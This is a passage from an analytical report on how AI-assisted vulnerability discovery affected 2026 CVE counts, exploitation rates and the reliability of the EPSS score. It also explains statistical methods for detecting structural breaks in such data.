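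FIRST's June update, by Gamblin and Leverett, gave AI a larger role in explaining the surge. According to APNIC's summary, it attributed the rise to rapid growth in AI-assisted discovery and to wider cataloguing. The update names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as tools that speed up the search for vulnerabilities. But the timing does not support Mythos as a cause of the early excess, because Anthropic announced it on 7 April, after the count had exceeded the monthly forecast for three months. Older models had helped find some flaws, including 22 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Still, wider cataloguing and a general rise in reporting explain the January to March excess better than any one new model does.

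However, the figure of less than 1% is a poor measure of how much AI contributed. It can include only flaws publicly credited to AI, and researchers who find a flaw with a language model need not say so. The number of CVEs can also be lower than the number of flaws. Gamblin credits Anthropic's models with 293 flaws fixed in two Firefox releases, but Mozilla published only 176 CVEs of any origin in those four months, so many of the 293 cannot have had their own entry by then.

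### The summer and autumn surge

The evidence that people were finding more flaws is much stronger from July on. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year before. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. An update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11. Together, these amount to about 2,000 more fixes than a year earlier, while the monthly total of CVEs was about 5,000 higher than in January. Fixes do not correspond exactly to new CVEs, but these companies were repairing their own products, so the increase in fixes has little to do with how broadly anyone catalogues flaws.

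Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws, and Chrome's director of engineering attributed the scale and speed of discovery to better AI models and investment in using them. Microsoft declined to comment on its figures and Oracle did not respond, so AI is only the likely explanation for their increases. The rise was also broad. In May, *The First CVE Wave* had already reported increases of more than 100% at VMware, Apache, HPE and F5, though Garrity, who wrote it, cautioned that AI could not be shown to account for all of them.

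Estimates of AI's share of the surge differ widely. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, whom Cornelißen quotes, thinks AI is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the CVEs published in that period. These counts are a minimum because they depend on people giving credit, and Bressers's estimate is an informed impression without a count to support it, so the true share could be almost anywhere between them.

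Delays make AI's contribution even harder to see. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told software maintainers about fewer than 10% of the 26,153 possible flaws its models had found. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 and the company had reported 5,087, which had led to 733 published advisories (Anthropic, 2026). Reporting is slow because people have to check each finding first. Some findings will never become CVEs, as with curl, a data-transfer tool whose maintainer confirmed only one of Mythos's five findings as a vulnerability. A finding made in April that does become a CVE may not enter the catalogue until winter, so a forecaster who looks only at CVE counts will learn of a jump in discovery months late.

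The same bottleneck affects how to interpret a falling count. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that dips often happen because people were ill or on holiday.

Other causes may have added to the surge. DefectDojo mentions backlogs, and says programmers with AI assistants write more code and therefore more bugs. It considers most of the rise permanent, but it had a commercial interest in the matter because it was about to sell code analysis based on Mythos. A table like Gamblin's for July to October, showing which organisations published the extra CVEs and when the flaws were first reported, would separate old backlog from new discoveries. It would not show which of the new flaws people had found with AI.

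On balance, two breaks probably overlapped. The first was largely a change in recording, though GitHub's figures suggest that discovery was already rising. The second, in the summer, was mostly a real rise in discovery. Gamblin's diagnosis of the first may have been broadly right and still have made the forecast worse, because it gave a good reason to expect the numbers to level off just before they doubled. (Whether attackers used more flaws as a result is a separate matter, and FIRST argued in June that the number needing urgent attention had stayed roughly flat.)

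### A range wide enough to hold

By mid-November, the 2026 total had passed every February figure for the year except the upper end of the 90% interval, 117,673, and it may pass that in December. CVE.ICU's count on 14 November was about 20,000 short, so passing it would take more than 426 new CVEs a day over the remaining 47 days. The National Vulnerability Database added 502 a day in September and 557 a day in the first 25 days of October. At either rate, the year would end above the interval. The result could still be close, because publication may slow over the holidays, and few new CVEs appear even on ordinary weekends.

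FIRST deserves some credit for making the interval wide. A range as narrow as the one for 2025 would have failed months earlier, and the February press release called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 realistic. But the interval stretched from a fall of 40% to more than a doubling. In the same press release, Leverett said that the difference between preparing for 30,000 vulnerabilities and for 100,000 "is not merely operational, it's strategic". Since 30,000 was right at the interval's lower edge and 100,000 was inside it, the forecast gave little help to a company that had to choose between those strategies.

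One year's result is also not enough to judge the interval. A range from zero to a million would have contained the actual count too, and even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval should miss the count about one year in ten. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, and FIRST makes one of these a year.

Its February outlook for later years already looks doubtful. The median forecast for 2027 was 51,018 vulnerabilities, which the catalogue would add in less than four months at the pace of September 2026. A full year at that pace would add about 181,000, close to the 2028 forecast's upper bound of nearly 193,000.

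## Did exploit prediction fail in 2026?

EPSS, a score that ranks CVEs, would have failed if attacked flaws no longer ranked near the top, if its probabilities no longer matched the frequency of attacks, or if attacks came before a flaw had a score. A surge in CVEs does not by itself show that any of these happened. A test of the ranking found no clear decline, but it was so small that it could hardly have detected anything less than total collapse. Checking the probabilities properly requires attack data that only EPSS's developers and their partners hold. Good evidence shows that some attacks came too early for any score, but this problem predates 2026.

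### Anthropic's advice and the replies

In its April guide, Anthropic told security teams to patch everything in KEV first, then every flaw above an EPSS threshold they choose. Anthropic said this would "turn thousands of open CVEs into a manageable queue", as quoted in CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026).

The people behind EPSS agreed, as expected. Michael Roytman, a co-founder of Empirical Security who helped create EPSS, compared it to a weather forecast. He said people don't carry an umbrella all the time because a model tells them when they are likely to need one. Ed Bellis, the company's chief executive, stressed scale. The US standards institute NIST had just reduced the number of CVEs it adds severity scores to, which Bellis attributed to its reliance on human analysts. EPSS, by contrast, is automated and scores every CVE daily.

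That is an advantage when the catalogue doubles, but it affects how many flaws a model can score, not how accurate the scores are. The weather comparison is also imperfect, because forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, while an attack can go unnoticed for months.

Ramy Houssaini, chief cyber solutions officer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told CSO Online that EPSS and the CVSS severity score are both "fundamentally outdated". He argued that EPSS relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data" although AI has cut the time attackers need to a few minutes, and that companies should turn to real-time defence, which Cloudflare sells. He is wrong about the 30 days, which is how far ahead EPSS forecasts. But the attack data used to fit the model do lag, probably by more than he suggested, because the developers have favoured using a full year of data. His objection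 is worth testing, and how much it matters depends on how many attacks really come within minutes and whether attackers still choose their targets much as they did a year ago.

Other reservations have little to do with AI. Aaron Weismann of Main Line Health, an American hospital group, doubted that hospitals and utilities with old equipment could patch fast enough to follow the advice. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* points out that EPSS doesn't account for a particular company's circumstances, such as which machines run the flawed software or whether an attacker could reach them. Its scores can therefore be right for the internet as a whole and still put the wrong flaw first for one company. Empirical Security sells models that fill this gap, so it has a reason to emphasise it. The limitation is real, but it was just as real in 2024,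 so it is not evidence that EPSS failed in 2026.

### A flat workload, measured with the score itself

In its June update, FIRST raised the CVE forecast to about 66,000 but said the number of flaws needing prompt action had stayed roughly flat. FIRST counted a flaw as needing action if it was in KEV or had an EPSS score above 10%.

This is a sensible figure for planning. A team that followed Anthropic's advice with a threshold of 10% would have had about as much work as before. But the figure is partly circular as evidence that the danger had not grown. If attackers use AI to exploit flaws that have no public exploit code, most of those flaws will keep their low scores and stay out of FIRST's count. In the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, the number of attacked flaws rose from about 25 to 65, while the number scoring above 10% stayed at 100.

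The KEV part of the count does not depend on EPSS, but CISA lists a flaw only once it knows of an attack, and it leaves out many exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers a longer list of exploited flaws kept by the security company VulnCheck. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws newly added to that list against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue.

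VulnCheck's list is a better test of FIRST's claim because compiling it doesn't require EPSS. The company added 495 flaws to it in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs rose by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to the figures Garrity gives for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). FIRST's conclusion therefore seems roughly right for the first half of the year, although its own evidence was weak. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

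### How much did attacks increase?

Google's figures are more alarming. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

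Since the periods differ in length, the monthly rates are a fairer comparison:

- 2025: 127 / 12 = 10.6 a month
- January to August 2026: 141 / 8 = 17.6 a month

At the 2025 rate, eight months would have produced about 85 exploited flaws. The actual count was 141, a rise of 67%. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, though Google may also have become better at noticing attacks.

Attackers exploited many more flaws each month in 2026 than in 2025, but about the same share of those disclosed. Google put the share at 0.23% for 2026, or one in 431, which implies about 61,000 disclosures. For 2025, dividing 127 exploited flaws by a total of 48,000 to 50,000 CVEs gives about 0.26%. The difference is too small to mean much, because the 2025 total comes from other tallies that do not match Google's exactly, and attackers had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in August 2026.

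The monthly rate is the better guide to how much danger defenders face. If attackers use 18 new flaws a month instead of 11, there are more ways into a company's network, and it is no comfort that the catalogue also contains thousands more flaws that nobody uses. The share is the chance that a newly disclosed flaw, picked at random, will turn out to be exploited. It is a base rate, so it matters for calibration. (Google's 0.23% cannot serve as the base rate for EPSS itself, which covers old flaws as well as new ones and counts any attempt that a sensor recognises.)

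The share of flaws that attackers use can also stay steady while the relation between a flaw's properties and its chance of attack changes. Suppose attackers used 10 of 1,000 flaws last year. This year the catalogue has 1,000 similar flaws and another 1,000 minor bugs that nobody would have recorded before. Attackers use 15 of the first group and 2 of the second. The overall share has dropped from 1% to 0.85%, but a flaw of the original kind is now one and a half times as likely to be attacked. This is a real possibility because the recording of CVEs changed so much in early 2026.

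Google's own risk ratings may point to something similar. Markovic reports that attackers used 75 flaws rated High Risk between January and August 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2025, which is four times as many per month. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 exploited flaws with other ratings in 2025 and 66 in 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. The whole increase was therefore in flaws rated High Risk. In Greig's report, the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee explains that exploiting these flaws has a notable direct effect, works reliably, and usually works on a wide scale. Unless Google's analysts became more willing to give that rating, attackers either had more such flaws to choose from or became better at using them.

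Google suggests that most of the growth came from n-days, possibly because attackers use AI to analyse patches. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and between 6 and 7 in 2026. The number of exploited n-days therefore at least doubled, but n-days account for only about four of the seven extra flaws a month. The 22 zero-days in August raised the 2026 zero-day average considerably. Over the previous seven months it was between 9 and 10.

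EPSS could in principle handle growth in n-days, because an n-day normally has a CVE entry, a score and a patch. But if attackers now work directly from patches, the score's reliance on public exploit code could be most harmful for n-days.

Other companies found smaller increases. The security company Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). It counted 146 in all of 2025 (SecurityBrief UK, *Rapid7 warns exploited software flaws more than double*, 2026).

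| Source | What it counts | Earlier monthly rate | Latest monthly rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploited flaws, by its own observation | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August 2026) | +67% |
| Rapid7 | Exploited flaws of high or critical severity | 12.2 (2025) | 14.3 (July to September 2026) | +18% |
| VulnCheck | All flaws newly known to be exploited | about 75 (July to December 2025) | 82.5 (January to June 2026) | +10% |

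The three companies count different things over different periods. For instance, a third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, many in WordPress plugins. Rapid7's quarterly figure could easily be 18% above average by chance. Still, the rows all show that exploitation rose, though more slowly than the number of CVEs.

Not every rise can be credited to the latest AI models. Rapid7's annual count had already doubled from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of intelligence, says that the explosion in discovery is real but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". He notes that only 8% of the threat reports his team tracked describe AI as an operational part of an attack. This is probably an underestimate, because an exploit written by a model may look the same to the victim as one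 written by a person.

### Did the ranking get worse?

None of these counts shows whether the attacked flaws had high EPSS scores beforehand. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) examined this in *Ties at the Top*, using two groups of CVEs, one published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and the other from January to March 2026. They used archived data to reconstruct each CVE's EPSS score 30 days after publication, and excluded any CVE that CISA had already added to KEV by then. They then assumed that a team could examine only 5% of the remaining CVEs, starting with the highest scores. A CVE counted as a hit if the team would have examined it and CISA added it to KEV within the following 180 days. They repeated the test with CVSS scores.

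| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Length of the list (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 (40%) | 3 (27%) |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 (13%) | 4 (36%) |
| Expected from a random list | 2 | 0.6 |
| Left out because already in KEV | 92 | 33 |

The 11 cases from early 2026 are too few to show that EPSS got worse, although it caught a smaller share of them than before and fell behind a severity score that was never meant to predict attacks. Across both periods, EPSS caught 19 of 51 later KEV entries. If those 19 had been scattered at random among the 51, three or fewer would have landed among the 11 from early 2026 about 34% of the time, so a drop of this size is quite likely even if nothing changed.

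The comparison could have detected very little with only 11 cases. If EPSS had caught just one of them, the probability of a result that low with an unchanged catch rate would still have been about 5.3%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. Only zero catches would have fallen below the threshold. Taken alone, three catches out of 11 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 61%, so the result shows neither that EPSS kept working nor that it failed.

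Other versions of the test give mixed results. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from 7 days after publication instead of 30, EPSS caught 23 of 60 later entries for 2025 and 6 of 16 for early 2026, or 38% both times. With a list twice as long, at 10% of all CVEs, it caught 20 of 40 for 2025 but still only 3 of 11 for early 2026. That result looks worse, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

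CVSS's apparent win is even less reliable. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so many flaws share a score. In the early 2026 group, 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 589 places on the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published first, which produced four hits. Other choices among the tied flaws would have produced between one and five hits, and a random choice would have averaged 2.6.

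The test's design limits it more than its size does. It leaves out flaws that CISA had listed by day 30, which were 92 of the 2025 flaws and 33 of those from early 2026. These make up 70% and 75% of the KEV entries in the two groups, so the test covers only the minority that CISA listed later. This was reasonable for the question Martinuz and Ceravolo asked, because a team doesn't need a prediction for a flaw that CISA has already listed. But if AI mainly speeds up attacks, most of its effect would be on the excluded flaws.

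The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the time before Mythos Preview from the time after. CISA could add a flaw from the 2025 group to KEV as late as July 2026, and one from the 2026 group as late as October, so both groups include outcomes from before and after April. Finally, the comparison uses KEV listings within six months, whereas EPSS forecasts a detected exploitation attempt within 30 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo acknowledge that their results do not measure calibration.

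The study does show that EPSS did much better than a random list in both periods. But even in 2025, well before the capability jump, it missed 24 of the 40 flaws later added to KEV, so a team could not have relied on its list to catch most of them.

### Are flaws found by AI more dangerous?

EPSS was trained on flaws that people mostly found with little help from AI. If AI finds a different kind of flaw, the patterns EPSS learned may fit it badly.

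Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is close to VulnCheck's overall figure of 1.4%, and he concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. Attackers had used one of the 126 CVEs he traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The 1.4% benchmark is a little high for a comparison with AI-found flaws. It is the number of flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same months. But 148 of those exploited flaws were more than a year old. Without them the figure drops to about 1.0%, which is a fairer benchmark if most of the AI-found flaws are recent. AI-found flaws may therefore be slightly more attractive to attackers than other new flaws, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

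Google found a clearer difference in what the flaws let attackers do. Half of those it judged likely to be AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of these flaws Medium Risk and 39% Low Risk, compared with 28% Medium and 69% Low for the others.

However, these percentages leave about 3% of each group rated above Medium. AI-found flaws were therefore no more likely to be rated High Risk or worse, and High Risk flaws accounted for the rise in exploitation. Google also thinks the difference arises largely because researchers often point their AI agents at important infrastructure. The profile could look quite different if they pointed the same agents at obscure programs. A difference due to the choice of targets would be a change in the mix of cases, which need not make the scores wrong.

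Hacktron, an AI research agent, discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven, according to Markovic. Even a correct score would have helped only a team able to act on it in less than a week. But BeyondTrust's software gives access to many other machines, so attackers might have been just as quick if a person had found the flaw. Mascellino reports that Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend.

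This evidence covers only flaws that researchers found and disclosed. If attackers use AI to find flaws and keep them secret, those flaws will not be among the 1,061. A low rate of exploitation among disclosed flaws is good news about disclosure, but it is weak evidence of what attackers do with the same tools.

AI products are also new targets. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in 2026, about half of them in frameworks that coordinate AI agents, and has confirmed attacks on only a handful. VulnCheck's broader list includes 28 exploited flaws in AI systems. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, an AI product, to break into VulnCheck's decoy machines and steal credentials. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote, so a team following Anthropic's advice would have had to rely on EPSS for both, even though EPSS has little history with this type of software.

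### Attacks before there is a score

Scores based on CVEs can't cover attacks on flaws that don't yet have a CVE identifier. In late August, attackers were already breaking into servers that ran PaperCut, a program that universities, companies and governments use to manage printers. PaperCut issued an emergency warning on the evening of 27 August, after information from a university customer's security team helped it reproduce the flaw. The next morning, *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the flaw did not yet have a CVE identifier. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026), published the same day, lists two CVE identifiers.

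Attackers had automated much of the campaign. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into 440 servers in 48 countries, some in under 30 seconds. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that there were hundreds of agents and that nearly half of the servers had links to education.

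EPSS could not score the flaws until they had identifiers, so no threshold would have flagged them before then. The case is evidence against EPSS only for break-ins during that period. After that, PaperCut's warning was a better guide than a forecast because it reported attacks that had already happened. PaperCut also told customers to take their servers off the public internet, which would have protected them without any score.

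VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps show how common such attacks are. It sorts the 495 newly exploited flaws by the time between CVE publication and the first evidence of an attack.

| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

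EPSS could not have warned about almost a quarter of the flaws. That share was 29% in 2025, so it showed no sign of growing in the first half of 2026. Google's figure of 22 exploited zero-days in August suggests that the summer may have been worse, but one month is not enough to tell.

The table is also the best available evidence against Houssaini's claim about minutes. For about 61% of the flaws, more than a month passed before anyone recorded an attack, long enough for a ranking to be useful. Rapid7 found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. Both findings can be right, because Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws, while VulnCheck's list includes many old flaws that attackers had only just started exploiting. A company should worry about the first few days for a serious flaw in a widely used product, but it also needs a way to rank the thousands of older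 flaws in its backlog.

The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm. An attack that reaches 395 organisations before most of them can react may do more damage than dozens of attacks on forgotten WordPress plugins. If the fast attacks are also the most harmful, EPSS could predict most exploited flaws well and still miss the ones that cause most of the damage.

### Testing version 5

Martinuz and Ceravolo used only version 4 scores. FIRST has published version 5 scores since 15 June, and the improvement that Empirical Security announced for version 5 comes from a test on data from early May, before the summer surge in CVEs.

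Martinuz and Ceravolo's study tracks outcomes for 180 days after each score. If it were repeated for version 5, using scores from 15 June, the first complete results would be available on 12 December 2026. Even then, the sample would probably be too small again, because it would include only a few months of KEV entries.

Calibration can be tested much sooner, because EPSS forecasts only 30 days ahead. The test would add up all the scores published on a given day and compare the total with the number of flaws that the sensors detect being attacked over the next 30 days. Running the same test on only the flaws scored below 1% would reveal more, since errors there are easy to miss. The article O'Reilly published in support of Anthropic's advice recommends that companies show their boards predicted and observed exploitation side by side. A single company will rarely see enough attacks to test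 the model this way, but Empirical Security and its data partners see thousands of attacked flaws a month.

Outsiders can test the ranking with records they already have. For each n-day in Google's count, they could compare the EPSS score on the day before the first known attack with the scores of similar flaws that nobody attacked. If the n-days behind the increase mostly had high scores, attackers have become busier but still choose their targets as the model predicts. If they mostly had low scores, the relation between a flaw's characteristics and its chance of being attacked has changed.

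## How can a break be detected, and how soon?

Testing past data for a break requires different methods from monitoring new data for one. Markovic reports that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. An analyst with both totals can test whether the rate changed. In the spring of 2026, she would have had only a few monthly counts, and would have had to decide whether a high one was chance or the start of a sustained increase.

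### Testing past data

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date known in advance. The analyst fits her model once to all T observations, then separately to those before and after the date, and adds up the squared errors (SSR) of each fit. The statistic is

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after) / k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (T − 2k)],

where k is the number of coefficients. Two separate fits never have larger errors than a single one, so evidence of a break is an improvement too large to be chance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) takes the critical values for a known date from the ordinary F distribution.

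For monthly counts, a likelihood ratio does the same job. If attacks on different flaws are independent, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Google's monthly rate was 10.6 in 2025, 17.6 in 2026 and 13.4 over the whole 20 months, so the statistic for a break on 1 January 2026 is

2 × [127 × ln(10.6/13.4) + 141 × ln(17.6/13.4)] = 17.3.

Chance alone would produce a value of 3.84 or more only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence against a constant rate but much weaker evidence that the rate changed on 1 January. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. A steady rise would also produce a significant result, because the average after any date would be higher than the average before it.

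When the date is unknown, the analyst can compute the statistic for every candidate date and take the largest:

sup F = max F(date).

Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, and Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large the maximum can get by chance. It needs a stricter critical value because each extra date is another opportunity for a false positive. In 20 months of data she might try 15 dates. If the 15 tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would find a break 1 − 0.95^15 = 54% of the time when nothing had changed. Neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so the true figure is lower, but it is still several times 5%. For a single coefficient, published tables raise the critical value from 3.84 to about 8.6. Google's figures pass this test as well, since the largest statistic can't be smaller than the 17.3 for 1 January. (If attacks come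 in clusters, so that monthly counts have twice the Poisson variance, the statistic halves to 8.7 and only just passes.)

Analysts usually exclude break dates in the first and last 15% of the data, because a handful of observations is too few to estimate a regime. This makes the test slow to detect recent breaks. Under the 15% rule, if a monthly series starts in January 2022, analysts cannot test for a break at the beginning of April 2026 until the series includes December 2026. A longer history makes the wait even longer. Excluding a smaller percentage shortens the wait, but it raises the critical value and makes estimates near the end of the series less reliable.

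The published tables also assume that, without a break, the data would be equally variable throughout. Boldea and Hall recommend finding the critical value by simulation instead. The analyst fits the model without a break, multiplies each error by a random number such as +1 or −1, adds the results back to the fitted values, and computes the largest F again. She repeats this several hundred times to see how large that F gets by chance.

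CVE counts in 2026 probably had two breaks, one around January and one in the summer. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) developed a sequence of tests for series with multiple breaks. The first tests no break against at least one, the next tests one against two, and so on, usually up to five. At each step the analyst keeps the breaks already found, searches each regime between them for one more, and takes the largest F statistic. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% false-positive rate for each of the five steps, which keeps the total at 5% or less. The minimum regime length still applies. In a five-year series, a 15% minimum is nine months, but January and July are six months apart, so the method could not find both breaks.

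### Monitoring new data

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum in 1954 for data that are still arriving. Each month, the analyst measures how much better the latest count, x_t, fits a specified new regime than the old one. She adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[P_new(x_t) / P_old(x_t)]).

She raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, S would fall far below zero during a long quiet period, and a later rise would have to make up that deficit before S could reach h.

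With Google's two rates and Poisson counts, the amount added each month is

x × ln(17.625 / 10.583) − (17.625 − 10.583) = 0.51x − 7.04.

Months with 14 or more exploited flaws therefore raise the total, and months with fewer lower it. The counts in the table are invented, and the new regime starts in month 4.

| Month | Exploited flaws | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.43 | 0 |
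| 2 | 15 | +0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 9 | −2.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | +1.63 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 16 | +1.12 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 20 | +3.16 | 5.91 |

At the old rate, the expected change in the total is −1.64 a month, so the total stays near zero. At the new rate, the expected change is +1.95 a month, so the total takes about 4 / 1.95 = 2.1 months to reach a threshold of 4 and about 2.6 months to reach a threshold of 5. Because the counts are monthly and vary by chance, the alarm would typically come after two or three counts, and sometimes later.

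A lower threshold detects a break sooner but causes more false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a guaranteed minimum of e^h observations for the average time to a false alarm, where h is the threshold.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 1.0 month |
| 3 | 20 months | 1.5 months |
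| 4 | 4.5 years | 2.1 months |
| 5 | 12 years | 2.6 months |
| 7 | 91 years | 3.6 months |

Raising the threshold is worthwhile, because each extra point adds only half a month to the delay and makes the guaranteed average time between false alarms 2.7 times as long. But no method can remove the delay entirely. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, explains the limit in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies a fixed amount of evidence on average, D, which is 1.95 here. If false alarms may come no more than once every γ observations on average, the analyst has to collect about ln γ of evidence before raising an alarm. For one false alarm in ten years, the delay is therefore ln(120) / 1.95, or about two and a half months. Weekly counts would not shorten it much, because each would carry only about a quarter of the evidence.

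The example also relies on hindsight, because the new rate of 17.6 comes from the 2026 data. According to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), the cumulative sum is exactly optimal if both regimes are known, which is rarely realistic. In December 2025, the analyst would have had to guess the new rate. If she had prepared for a doubling of the old rate, she would have lost little, since the total would still have risen by 1.63 a month. If she had prepared for a tripling, the total would have tended to fall by 1.80 a month, because 17.6 is closer to the old rate than to 31.7, and she might never have had an alarm. It is therefore safer to prepare for a fairly small change, or to run several cumulative sums side by side and accept more false alarms.

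The old rate is uncertain too. A count of 127 in one year is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 13 a month. If the true rate was near the top of that range, false alarms would be much more frequent than she intended.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid having to specify the new regime. They compute a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last break. Each month, a run of length r either continues or ends:

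- weight of r + 1 = old weight of r × P(x_t | last r months) × (1 − H)
- weight of 0 = sum over all r of old weight of r × P(x_t | last r months) × H

Here H is the chance of a break in any given month. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probabilities.

Suppose an analyst has a year with 127 exploited flaws, followed by the monthly counts of 17, 16 and 20 from months 4 to 6 of the table. She expects one break every five years and assumes only that the new monthly rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 15, which allows a wide range of rates. The probability of a break just before or during those three months is about 25%, or about 65% if she expects one break a year. The cumulative sum had already passed 5 by then, but only because its user had supplied the right new rate.

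The answer depends heavily on H, and nobody knows how often to expect a capability jump. Adams and MacKay assumed an average gap between breaks of 250 trading days for share prices and 1,000 weeks for coal-mine explosions. Their method also treats the data within a regime as coming from one fixed distribution, so it is poorly suited to gradual drift.

### Small changes and small samples

The evidence gained each month, D, is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the rate, so small changes take much longer to detect. Rapid7's count of serious exploited flaws rose by only 18%, from 12.2 to 14.3 a month. D is then 0.18, and a cumulative sum would take about 22 months to reach a threshold of 4. By then another AI model would probably have changed the rate again.

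Catalogue listings are even scarcer. Suppose CISA lists an average of 12 relevant flaws a quarter. A single quarter would need at least 19 listings for the increase to be significant at the 5% level. The true rate would have to almost double, to about 22 or 23 a quarter, to give an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

Tests of ranking power have the same problem. If EPSS normally catches 40% of these flaws, as Martinuz and Ceravolo found for 2025, the catch rate would have to fall to about 7% for a test on one quarter's data to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With a full year of 48 flaws, a fall to about 23% would be enough. A quarterly result of "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that the catch rate has held.

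### How late outcomes slow detection

These delays start only when the data arrive, so label delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data, adds to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that its counts may change as people discover past incidents. Martinuz and Ceravolo allowed 180 days for a flaw to be listed, so they had to wait until 27 October 2026 for the last outcomes of flaws published by the end of March.

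Incomplete data can hide a break entirely. Suppose that by the end of each month, analysts know about only 60% of the flaws that attackers first exploited that month. At the new rate of 17.6 a month, they would count about 10.6, which is the old rate. A cumulative sum that compared these early counts with the completed figures for 2025 would stay near zero.

One solution is to wait for complete data. If that takes three months, the alarm for a threshold of 4 comes after about five months (2.1 + 3). A better solution is to compare each new month's early count with the early counts from 2025, using archived copies that show how many flaws analysts knew about at the end of each month. Both rates then fall to 60% of their complete values, and so does the evidence, to 1.17 a month. The alarm therefore comes after about 3.4 months instead of five.

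This works only if the share of attacks that surfaces promptly stays the same. *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, gives an example of how a new data source can change that share. VulnCheck began using CrowdSec's data in 2025, and CrowdSec quickly became one of the largest first reporters of newly exploited flaws. An analyst can leave out the new source and rerun the test, as with the detections added for version 4 of EPSS.

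### Which data to monitor

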